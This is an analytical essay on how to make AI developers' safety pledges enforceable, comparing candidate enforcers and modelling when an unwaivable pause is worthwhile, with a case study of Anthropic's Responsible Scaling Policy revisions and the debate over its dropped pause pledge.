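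The strongest objection to giving employees the right to enforce is that the company hires, pays and can dismiss them. An employee with $2 million in stock also gains $100,000 if a release raises the share price by 5%. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned, a practice it dropped in 2024 after press reports. Employees who leave would also lose their right to enforce the promise unless the contract let them keep it, as the Ben & Jerry's merger agreement did for ousted directors.

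Business customers would rely on a warranty, a contractual assurance about a product. A bank buying access to a model could require the developer to confirm that it had completed certain tests, and get a right to a refund or a court order if it had not. Large customers can afford lawyers, and they could face legal claims if a model injures their clients. They may also have enough buying power to demand information that the public never sees.

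But customers want the model, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. A developer could offer a bank a discount for waiving the warranty, and the bank would see this as ordinary business. Customers also tend to discover problems by using a product, so they may notice a breach only after release.

### Insurers and rival developers

An insurer could make safety tests a condition of covering a developer's liability and demand access to records before agreeing to a policy. It would have funds and expertise in assessing risk, and would itself lose money if an accident led to claims.

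The limit on the policy greatly weakens this incentive. Suppose the expected harm of 100 represents a 1% chance of an accident that costs 10,000. An insurer that covers the first 500 expects to pay 5, so its share of the harm is 0.05. It would need to cover at least 3,000 for its expected loss to match the 30 the developer stands to gain. An insurer can also charge a higher premium instead of insisting on the test. From the public's point of view, the developer is then buying off the insurer, but insurance normally works this way, so a ban on payments would make little sense.

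Competing developers could each promise the others not to release a model that failed an agreed test. They have the skill to assess one another's models and a motive to report cheating, since a competitor's release would take customers from them. If one developer's model failed the test and its release would cost a rival 40 in lost business, the rival would refuse a payment of 30 to waive the promise. This protection is weakest when commercial pressure affects the whole industry. If both developers' models failed, each might prefer both releasing to both pausing, and they could exchange waivers without payment.

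Competition law is an even greater obstacle. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay products can look like one. A safety motive may not make such a promise legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the defense that a ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. An agreed method for testing models is easier to defend than an agreed pause, because each company can still decide when to release. The Justice Department can say in advance that it does not intend to challenge an agreement, but customers could still sue, as some did in September 2026 over the companies' calls for slower development. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law.

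### A trust, a foundation or a nonprofit

A developer could instead make its promise to a purpose trust, the legal form of Anthropic's Trust, and name someone who could sue the trustees if they neglect their duties. As the promisee, the trust could enforce the contract directly, like the unions under the Accord. The developer could fund monitoring with a large gift at the start, so the trust would not have to defend its budget each year.

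The idea of hiring an enforcer comes from charity law. Manne (1999), in *Agency Costs and the Oversight of Charitable Organizations*, proposed that nonprofits or their founders contract with independent agents who would monitor the organisation and, where appropriate, enforce its charter in court. These agents could act without waiting for an overworked attorney general, and the law would not have to let every member of the public sue.

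Some evidence suggests that a right to sue affects how organisations behave. *Valuing the Right to Sue* compared the tax returns of American private foundations across states with different rules on donor lawsuits. Where donors could sue, donations were substantially higher and administrative costs took up a smaller share of spending. The effects were smaller and less precisely estimated for large operating charities, which resemble AI developers more than grant-making foundations do. The findings also may not carry over to hired enforcers, who would be protecting strangers rather than their own gifts.

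The main objection to a trust is that its enforcer might have no personal stake. The survival condition would then give the enforcer no reason to refuse a payment from the developer, so whether it refused would depend on its legal duties and on who chose it. If the developer appointed the enforcer and could amend the trust, the developer might not need to pay anyone. It would be better to have several outside bodies, such as a scientific academy and a consumer group, appoint the enforcer and to require a court's approval for any amendment.

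A foundation could hold a veto share, a special share that lets its holder block certain company actions. In 2018 the founders of Ecosia, a German search engine that uses its profits to plant trees, gave the Purpose Foundation a 1% stake that lets it veto a sale of the company. The foundation has no large block of ordinary stock that would let it profit from a sale. An AI company could use a similar share to protect its safety framework and the rules for changing it.

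If a foundation owned many ordinary shares in addition to a veto share, it would gain from a profitable but risky release, as the OpenAI Foundation would. This dependence on the company's success can influence the foundation's judgment as effectively as a bribe, which is the strongest objection to making a foundation the enforcer. The veto share should therefore carry no right to profits, and the foundation should have another source of income.

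A bond would give a nonprofit a financial reason to look for breaches. The developer would deposit 50 with an independent agent, who would pay it to the nonprofit if the developer released a model that had failed its test. The nonprofit could use the prospect of this payment to raise money for investigators and lawyers.

A nonprofit that collects the bond after a breach would gain nothing from a pause, so it would sell the developer a waiver, just as the investors would in the original example. The contract should therefore let the nonprofit claim the bond but not waive it. The developer would then have to pause or lose 50, so a release worth 30 would no longer be profitable. A court might still refuse to enforce a very large bond on the grounds that it is a penalty, and a smaller bond would not stop a sufficiently profitable release.

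### Citizens and whistleblowers

Legislatures can give people the right to sue an AI company whether or not the company agrees to it. A state could let any resident ask a court to stop a release that breached the developer's safety framework, or let an employee sue for penalties on the state's behalf. California already lets employees do this for workplace violations under its Private Attorneys General Act, which sends most of the penalties to the state and requires a court to approve settlements. Current state laws on safety frameworks give private citizens no such right.

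Giving citizens the right to sue lets the people at risk enforce a commitment, and a developer would find it very hard to buy them off because another citizen could bring the same claim. Their main weakness as enforcers is that most lack the information to tell whether a developer ran a test properly. Whistleblowers have that information, and a share of the penalty would help them find lawyers and compensate them for damage to their careers. The best arrangement might let whistleblowers start a case and have an official or an endowed trust carry it through.

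Recent proposals mostly protect whistleblowers without giving them the right to enforce safety commitments. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would let employees who suffered retaliation for reporting AI dangers seek reinstatement and compensation, but it would not let them stop a release.

The strongest objection to citizen suits is that too many people with different aims could sue, as with a contract that names the public. A notice period and a single specialised court would reduce the burden of multiple suits. In federal court, citizens would also need to show a personal injury. In 2000, the Supreme Court allowed whistleblowers to sue under the False Claims Act without one, reasoning that the government had assigned them part of its own claim. But a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that this arrangement was unconstitutional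 because nobody had properly appointed the whistleblowers. State courts would avoid some of these difficulties.

### The Windfall Clause

The best-developed proposal for a binding promise by AI companies concerns money. Under a Windfall Clause, a company would agree in advance to donate part of any extraordinary profits from AI. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggested rates that rise with a company's profits as a share of the world economy:

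| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share donated within that band |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company that earned $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would owe about $488 billion for the year. If the company had only a 1% chance of ever reaching that level, its promise would cost about $649 million in present value at signing. Like a promise to pause, this promise costs little unless an unlikely event happens.

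The longer report, also called *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), proposed that the company contract directly with the distributors, the bodies that would receive and spend the money, to help make the promise enforceable. The distributors could agree to do something in return, such as publicise the company's philanthropy, so that the promise would be an ordinary contract instead of a gift. Even without that, the report argued, courts could enforce the promise under the rules on charitable pledges.

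O'Keefe and colleagues then considered how a company might escape the clause. It could move its profits to a subsidiary, so they said the clause should cover the whole corporate group. It might also use its wealth to wear down the distributors in court or corrupt officials. They suggested making the company pay the distributors' legal fees, giving the distributors an ownership stake, choosing courts with a wide reach, and letting the distributors use any AI system that would give the company an advantage in litigation. For one version of the distributing fund, they adopted Manne's idea of contract plaintiffs, outsiders with a right to sue the fund's managers. They acknowledged that there were probably other ways to escape the clause.

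Distributors that would receive money under a Windfall Clause have more reason to refuse to renegotiate than investors who can enforce a safety pledge. Every dollar the company avoids paying is a dollar the distributor loses, so they can't both gain from reducing the payment. This protects the promise only if the people who run the distributor put its interests first. OpenAI's profit cap resembled a Windfall Clause, and the nonprofit that would have received the profits above the cap agreed to give them up in exchange for shares.

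A promise not to release a model is different because breaking it can harm everyone even if the promisee loses nothing. The Windfall Clause would not control releases, and the report proposed that any shares given to distributors be non-voting. The clause might still reduce the temptation to cut corners, since the winner of a race would keep less of the profit. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examined this with a mathematical model of competing developers. In the model, firms benefited from joining in a wide range of scenarios and rarely wished to withdraw, even after learning how capable their competitors were. This is encouraging, but a model of rational firms cannot show that a real company would hand over hundreds of billions of dollars.

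A later post by a law student, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, was less optimistic about English courts. If a company sold its most promising technology before earning any windfall, the distributor would have to prove how much it had lost. A judge might dismiss the lost profits as "remote speculation". The company could then choose to break its promise, because keeping it would have a certain cost and breaking it would carry only a small chance of paying damages. The post suggested letting a panel of experts set the damages, but noted that developers would push for sceptics to be on it.

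The post advises stating in the contract that a court order is the primary remedy. This is at least as useful for safety commitments, because damages for a skipped test are just as hard to calculate. A judge could still refuse the order, especially if it would force the company to break a contract with an innocent third party. A safety contract should therefore require the developer to tell any buyer or licensee of the model about the restriction before signing a deal with them.

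### The industry's proposed safety body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test powerful models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. Kahn (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* that support was growing within weeks.

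Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of the three leading companies wanted different kinds of enforcer. Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a federal agency that would have the power to block releases from the start. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind favoured an industry-funded body under federal oversight. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but might later become a condition of selling a model. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a US-led international forum that would use access to models and markets to encourage compliance.

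Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating an industry-run body for AI safety standards. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that talks had begun before Amodei publicly called for coordination on September 12. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the companies hoped to launch a body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027.

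Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors. The companies had wanted federal involvement, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李), adds that the body would specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. The organisers had not decided whether it would test models itself or how membership would work.

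Stan noted that they also had not said what the body could do to a member that broke the rules. None of its reported functions would let it fine a company or block a release. It might still help by turning vague promises into testable ones. It could also supply standards for the audits that six companies accepted in their September accord with the White House. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) described that accord as a path towards self-regulation.

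A voluntary authority over AI companies would lack the legal backing that FINRA has. Federal law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join FINRA, so a firm that it expels may have to leave the business. FINRA can also fine and suspend its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve most changes to FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. An AI company could presumably resign from a voluntary authority and keep selling models, and the members might be able to relax the authority's rules together whenever they all found them inconvenient.

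Members could give the authority real power by contract. Each member could let the authority seek a court order against an untested release, deposit a bond that the authority could not waive, and promise two years' notice before resigning. An outside body would have to approve any weakening of the rules, because otherwise the members could renegotiate all of these terms. Members would need careful advice on competition law, particularly if the agreement let established companies delay a newcomer.

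Some competitors already suspect that motive. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Both men run competing companies, but their concern is reasonable because the members would help write rules that competitors might later have to follow.

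An early version of SB 813, a bill California considered in 2025, would have let the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. The state could have withdrawn a lax certifier's licence. But developers would have chosen their certifier, so certifiers might have competed for business by being lenient.

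### How the candidates compare

None of the candidates meets all five conditions, but some could compensate for each other's weaknesses. A purpose trust with its own money could hold the contractual right, whistleblowers could supply information, and a court could review any waiver. If the trust failed to act, a statute could let citizens do so. The table assumes each candidate has the legal form described above and only the extra protections its entry mentions.

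| Candidate | Loses from a breach | Can detect a breach | Can afford to act | Hard to remove or pay off | Can speak for those at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Slightly, and may profit | Yes | Rarely | No | Partly |
| Business customers | Sometimes | Usually after release | If large | No | No |
| Insurers | Up to the policy limit | If the policy gives access | Yes | No | No |
| Rival developers | Yes, through lost business | Partly | Yes | Not if all want a waiver | No |
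| Purpose trust | Not personally | If the contract gives access | If endowed | If insiders cannot amend it | If outsiders choose the trustees |
| Foundation with a veto share | Little, and may profit if it owns other shares | If the charter gives access | If it has separate income | If the charter protects the share | If its purpose is public |
| Nonprofit with a bond | No, it gains | If the contract gives access | If donors fund it in advance | Only if it cannot waive the bond | Partly |
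| Citizens under a statute | Yes, but each bears little | Rarely | If the loser pays their fees | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblowers under a statute | Slightly, and may profit | Yes | If they share the penalty | With legal protection and court approval | Partly |
| The proposed industry body | No | Probably | If members fund it | No | No |

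## What it costs to make a commitment impossible to renegotiate

An enforcer that refuses every offer to renegotiate protects the public from a dangerous release, but it also blocks harmless changes. Making a promise harder to change therefore prolongs its mistakes, such as a required test that measures the wrong thing or a pause that achieves little because a competitor releases a similar model anyway.

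### When a pause that nobody can waive is worth having

In the running example, a model fails its safety test, and releasing it would earn the developer 30 and cause the public an expected harm of 100. Suppose the test can be wrong, and let *p* be the chance that the failed test is a false alarm and the model is harmless. If the alarm is real, the expected harm is still 100. Let *a* be the share of that harm that one company's pause prevents, since some of it may happen anyway if rivals don't pause.

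If insiders can waive the pause freely, they will, and the developer gains 30. If nobody can waive it, the developer loses the 30 and the public avoids an expected harm of 100*a*(1 − *p*). The pause that nobody can waive is therefore better overall when

100*a*(1 − *p*) > 30.

If the pause averts all the harm (*a* = 1), it is worth having as long as *p* is below 0.7. If it averts half the harm (*a* = 0.5), *p* must be below 0.4. If it averts less than 30% of the harm, it is not worth having even when the test is never wrong.

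A fairly good test can still produce a high *p* if few models are dangerous. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 9 of them but also fails 18 of the 90 harmless ones. Then 18 of the 27 failures are false alarms, so *p* is 0.67, just inside the limit for *a* = 1. If the test failed 27 harmless models instead, *p* would be 0.75, and it would be better to let insiders waive the pause.

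The formula counts only the developer's profit as the cost of pausing. Customers who would have benefited from the model also lose, which makes a rigid pause harder to justify. But rivals who release their own models during the pause supply some of the same benefits. If a rival's release causes half the harm and earns the rival 15, the net cost of the pause is only 15, and the limit on *p* returns to 0.7. The objection that rivals will not pause is therefore weaker than it looks, unless the rivals are more careless than the company that pauses, in which case *a* could even be negative.

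Letting enforcers sell waivers does not fully solve the problem of false alarms. Suppose everyone learns that a failed test was a mistake. An enforcer would lose nothing from the release, but it could still demand 25, because the developer would pay up to 30. One such payment only transfers money to the enforcer. But if ten enforcers must all consent and each demands 5, the total is 50, which is more than the developer will pay, so a harmless model stays unreleased. Requiring many consents therefore makes it harder to correct mistakes as well as to buy off enforcers.

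### Mortgages that were hard to modify

The American housing crash gave economists a chance to measure what happens when people cannot easily rewrite a contract. A lender often loses more by seizing and selling a house than by accepting smaller payments, so renegotiating may be better for both sides. But lenders had securitised many mortgages, meaning they had sold them to trusts that sold securities to investors. A separate company, the servicer, collected the payments under a contract that could limit the changes it made to loans, and the investors were too scattered to rewrite that contract.

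In *Securitization and Distressed Loan Renegotiation* (2010), Piskorski, Seru and Vig compared securitised loans with similar loans that banks had kept. Among borrowers who had fallen seriously behind, foreclosure rates were 3 to 7 percentage points (13% to 32%) lower for the bank-held loans. They also ran a second comparison, because banks might have kept the better loans. Sale contracts often let investors return a loan if the borrower defaulted soon after the sale. Loans that defaulted just before the deadline often went back to the seller, while similar loans that defaulted just after it stayed securitised. The returned loans also had fewer foreclosures.

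Adelino, Gerardi and Willen (2013) disagreed about the cause in *Why Don't Lenders Renegotiate More Home Mortgages?* They looked for changes in the loans' terms and found that lenders rarely renegotiated either kind, especially early in the crisis. A 2009 version of the paper found payment reductions for only about 3% of seriously delinquent loans. It also found that about 30% of these borrowers recovered without help, while 30% to 45% of those who received a modification fell seriously behind again within six months. A lender that cannot tell these groups apart wastes many of its concessions, so it might refuse to renegotiate even if no contract prevented it.

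The two papers measured different things, since a bank can delay a foreclosure without changing the loan. Using data that identified renegotiations more directly, Agarwal and colleagues (2011) found in *The Role of Securitization in Mortgage Renegotiation* that lenders were 26% to 36% more likely to renegotiate bank-held loans than comparable securitised ones, a difference of about 4 to 6 percentage points. Securitisation probably blocked some useful changes, but lenders seldom renegotiated even when they were fully free to do so.

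The comparison is limited evidence about rigid promises. These contracts rarely banned loan modifications outright, and servicers also had financial reasons to prefer foreclosure. Some of the difference may therefore come from how servicers were paid rather than from rules that nobody could change.

### Bonds that need each holder's consent

American law makes a company's promise to pay its public bondholders unusually hard to change. Under the Trust Indenture Act of 1939, a company that has sold bonds to the public generally cannot reduce or postpone payments to a bondholder without that holder's consent. The rule protects small investors from a majority of bondholders who might have other interests, such as shares in the company. But it also encourages each bondholder to refuse a reduction and hope the others accept one.

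*Troubled Debt Restructurings* (Gilson, John and Lang, 1990) studied 169 listed American companies that got into severe financial trouble between 1978 and 1987. Eighty restructured their debts privately, and the other 89 went into bankruptcy. Private deals were more common when a company owed more of its debt to banks and had fewer classes of lender. That fits the idea that requiring more consents obstructs useful changes, but companies that borrow from banks differ from others in many ways, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the consent rule.

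Argentina shows how much a holdout can demand. In 2001 it defaulted on bonds whose terms it could not change without each holder's consent. Holders of about 93% of the debt accepted new bonds worth far less, but a group of hedge funds refused. They persuaded a New York court to stop Argentina from paying the other bondholders unless it also paid the funds, which led to another default in 2014. In 2016 Argentina agreed to pay the four largest holdouts about $4.65 billion, 75% of what they claimed.

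In 2012, Greece's parliament instead changed the law so that a two-thirds majority could bind every holder of bonds governed by Greek law, and the government then exchanged all of those bonds. Bonds governed by foreign law kept their old voting rules, and holders of about €6.4 billion of debt did not take part. Greece avoided a long fight over most of its debt, but only by changing the rules after investors had bought the bonds.

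Even a strict consent rule protects only the terms it covers. In *Marblegate v. Education Management* (2017), a federal appeals court held that the 1939 Act protects a bondholder's legal right to payment but not the ability to collect in practice. A company could therefore leave the terms of the debt unchanged and move the assets that would have paid it. Similarly, an AI company that could not change its promise to pause might redefine the test that triggers the pause.

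### The halted sale of Hershey

In July 2002, the trustees of a fund for a Pennsylvania school for disadvantaged children announced a plan to sell the fund's controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company. Much of the fund's wealth was in that one company, so a sale would have spread its risk. The state's attorney general, who was running for governor, argued that the sale would hurt the local community. He obtained a preliminary court order against it, and the trustees dropped the plan.

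*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) estimates the cost from Hershey's share price. The price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the planned sale and fell to $65 after the trustees abandoned it. Allowing for market movements, the plan raised the price by more than 25%, and the cancellation lowered it by nearly 12%. Klick and Sitkoff concluded that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of stockholders' wealth, including about $850 million of the trust's.

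This is strong evidence that an enforcer can hurt the people it is supposed to protect, since the children were the trust's main beneficiaries, but weaker evidence that society lost $2.7 billion. A buyer might have paid more for Hershey because it planned to close factories, and share prices don't include what the workers and the town would have lost. Share prices would be just as misleading about AI safety, because if an enforcer stopped a profitable but catastrophic release, the developer's shares might fall and an event study would record only the shareholders' loss.

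### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, shows what can happen when insiders can easily correct a promise. The first version, in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with each higher level requiring stronger safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever it could not meet the requirements for the next level. The change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes this as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

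Anthropic's board could always change the pledge by amending the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The 2023 version also allowed for the possibility of loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly. The 2024 version had a broader exception: Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones.

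| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Pledges to pause if safeguards are not ready |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Keeps the pledge, doubles the maximum time between tests to six months, and stops treating a model's ability to copy itself as an automatic trigger |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Adds a weapons threshold and drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
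| May 2025 | 2.2 | No longer requires level 3 security to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Replaces the pledge to pause |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research and says Anthropic may pause in other cases |
| April 2026 | 3.2 | Lets the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| May 2026 | 3.3 | Revises the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
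| July 2026 | 3.4 | Revises the research threshold again and narrows the group of staff who must receive fully unredacted risk reports |

Some of the early changes corrected rules that Anthropic had written with little experience. Anthropic (2026) reports that in the policy's first year it completed one round of tests three days late because staff were improving them, and that it then lengthened the interval between rounds to avoid rushed work. It also decided that a model's ability to copy itself, at the level Anthropic had first chosen, did not call for the stronger safeguards. A promise that nobody could change would have kept both mistakes in force. However, Anthropic was judging its own rules, and it made the 2025 change to level 3 security in the same month that it first had to apply that level.

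On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was increasingly difficult to rule out. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. As before, the board only had to consult the Trust, so nobody outside the company had to consent to the change.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had been slow to act, and a single company might be unable to achieve the safeguards that later levels required. The thresholds were ambiguous in biology, for example, because Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, so Anthropic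 still did not know *p* in the formula, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

The announcement cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that security measures could not currently stop the most capable state-backed thieves. Anthropic could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

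Version 3.0 emphasises rivals, the *a* in the formula. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could be less safe. It also wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it gave up the pledge before anyone could see whether it would have had to pause or what a pause would have achieved.

### What replaced the pledge

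The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises a delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead in highly capable models. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In the second situation, Anthropic would delay until its own precautions were at least as good. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it promises a significant effort to do so, but not necessarily a delay.

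Version 3.0 also added a potentially important check. Anthropic must regularly publish a risk report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. Normally the chief executive and the responsible officer approve the report. If the decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that competitors create the same risks anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve it. The Trust can therefore veto the use of an argument that a company could otherwise make whenever a pause became expensive, though the board can amend that rule too.

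GovAI, a research organisation, called its first reaction to the update "rather negative", but noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards. The policy's non-binding goals have also led to some work. One goal was to build a system by January 1, 2027 that was at least as good as outside researchers at finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it completed this goal on October 6, 2026, though it set the goal and judged the result itself.

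The threshold for automated AI research has mattered more than the formal amendment rule, which has stayed the same. Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In version 3.4, Anthropic revised it so that a constant or slowing overall pace would not count, even if progress were much faster than without AI, reasoning that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration. That explanation is sensible, but the change shows how a company can alter when a promise applies without changing what it promises to do.

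Even under the looser wording, Anthropic soon said it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) reports that the company told investors this on November 10, 2026, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Its promise to delay if it is in the lead still applies only when there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. With OpenAI and Google close behind or level, Anthropic probably has no such evidence, so that promise does not require it to pause.

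### Whether companies should bind themselves in advance

The fullest defence of the change is Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky knows the policy in detail because he worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, then later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite. He also has a financial interest in the company's success because he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

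He mainly argues that a rigid commitment is dangerous when its drafters do not understand the situation it will cover. It can lead a company to take the wrong action, or a very burdensome one that reduces risk only a little. Companies and politicians may then turn against safety rules in general. He thinks the old policy was heading that way. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to meet the matching security requirements in time without slowing down drastically, potentially for years.

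Karnofsky also argues that severe consequences distort risk assessment. If a company must stop when it admits that a model is dangerous, its staff are under pressure to conclude that the model is safe. They can report more honestly when there is no automatic penalty. He prefers public goals that are ambitious but achievable, and gives the example of Anthropic's protections against users who try to trick Claude into helping with biological weapons. The old policy made many teams cooperate on those protections, and he doubts they would have done so without it.

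He accepts that a pause by one company could sometimes be right, but does not think anyone can yet write down reliable conditions for it. He expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, a lone pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that Anthropic took a similar position that June, conceding that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to others.

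Critics replied that Anthropic had presented the policy as binding. One recalled its employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Others said that people had chosen careers partly because of the pledge. Critics argued that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when competitors did, it could have said so from the start. They also argued that if its leaders could remove any condition they disliked, a pause really depended on whether those leaders still wanted one.

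Karnofsky agrees that people could easily think the promise was binding and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. He points out that the company always had the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. He was surprised to have seen so few specific examples of people making important plans because of the pledge. He also rejects the idea that the company could change the policy at any time, because he began pushing for the new version in February 2025 and it took a year.

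That year of work is some evidence of internal friction, but the friction did not come from anyone who would suffer from a dangerous release. Karnofsky's objections are persuasive against a permanent rule with vague thresholds, but much less so as a reason to leave changes to the company, because an independent body could also have corrected a bad threshold. His point about distorted assessments also supports having someone outside the company run the tests.

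### A pause that Anthropic chose for itself

Anthropic's conduct in November 2026 supports part of Karnofsky's case. No clause in the policy seems to have required a pause, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January, and quotes Amodei on an earlier case in which Anthropic limited its staff's use of a new model while it improved monitoring.

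Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This suggests that investors do not always treat a pause as a loss, so the 30 in the running example may sometimes be too high. But the evidence is thin. Amodei's essay contained many other proposals, and Nolan notes that rumours of a breakthrough against encryption had circulated over the weekend. A six-week delay is also far less damaging than the pause of several years that Karnofsky feared.

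Amodei thinks stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That may reassure outsiders who trust his judgment, but those who doubt it have no more power to hold him to this statement than to the 2023 pledge.

### Rules between rigidity and free amendment

Four kinds of rule fall between allowing no changes to a promise and allowing any change at will, and each risks different mistakes.

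| Rule | Dangerous release it may allow | Useful change it may block |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | One that the company postpones until the promise ends | Any correction before the promise ends |
| Notice period | One that is still profitable after the wait | An urgent correction |
| Outside approval | One that the approver wrongly accepts | A harmless change that the approver wrongly refuses |
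| Condition about rivals | One that the company excuses by exaggerating a rival's progress | A release during a pointless pause, if the company underestimates a rival |

An expiry date limits how long a bad rule can last. A developer could promise that for the next two years it will not release models that fail a particular test, since better tests should exist after that. But the company can wait for the promise to expire and then release a model that failed. If releasing the model is worth 30, it fails 20 days before the promise expires, and each day of delay costs 1, the company loses 20 by waiting and keeps 10. The parties could reduce this problem by keeping the old promise in force until they agree on a replacement, but then a party that likes the old terms can refuse every new one.

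A notice period gives outsiders time to object, but a short one may not deter a dangerous release. If each day of delay reduces the developer's gain of 30 by 1, as before, a 14-day wait still leaves it with 16. Notice delays harmless releases as much as dangerous ones, so a longer period also increases the loss when the test is wrong. It makes sense to require notice only for changes that weaken a promise, although companies and critics may disagree about which changes do.

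Amodei has proposed a related wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version, which could grow longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). This slows development but doesn't give anyone notice of a change in the policy. Still, the trial suggests that at least one leading company thinks it can tolerate a two-week delay.

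Outside approval can do better than either extreme if the approver is competent. Suppose half of failed tests are false alarms (*p* = 0.5) and an outside reviewer decides whether to waive each pause. The reviewer wrongly releases one in five dangerous models and wrongly blocks one in five harmless ones. The table shows each rule's average benefit to society compared with letting insiders waive the pause.

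| Who can waive the pause | Pause averts all the harm | Pause averts half the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody | 20 | −5 |
| A reviewer who is wrong one time in five | 25 | 5 |
| A reviewer who is never wrong | 35 | 10 |

Here even an imperfect reviewer is better than a ban on waivers, and when the pause averts only half the harm, the reviewer turns a loss into a gain. But if pressure from the developer led the reviewer to release two dangerous models in five, the 25 would fall to 18, and a ban would be better. The reviewer therefore needs the same independence as any other enforcer. Anthropic's requirement that the Trust approve certain risk reports is a step toward this, though it covers only one kind of argument for going ahead.

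A pledge conditional on rivals avoids a pause that achieves nothing, but its effect depends heavily on who must prove whether the company is ahead. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead lets it continue when its lead is uncertain. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a rival is close behind, and that a pause would avert 20% of the harm if the rival is close and all of it otherwise, or 76% on average. By the formula, a pause that nobody can waive is then worthwhile as long as *p* is below about 0.6, but Anthropic's promise would not require one because the evidence that it is ahead is unclear.

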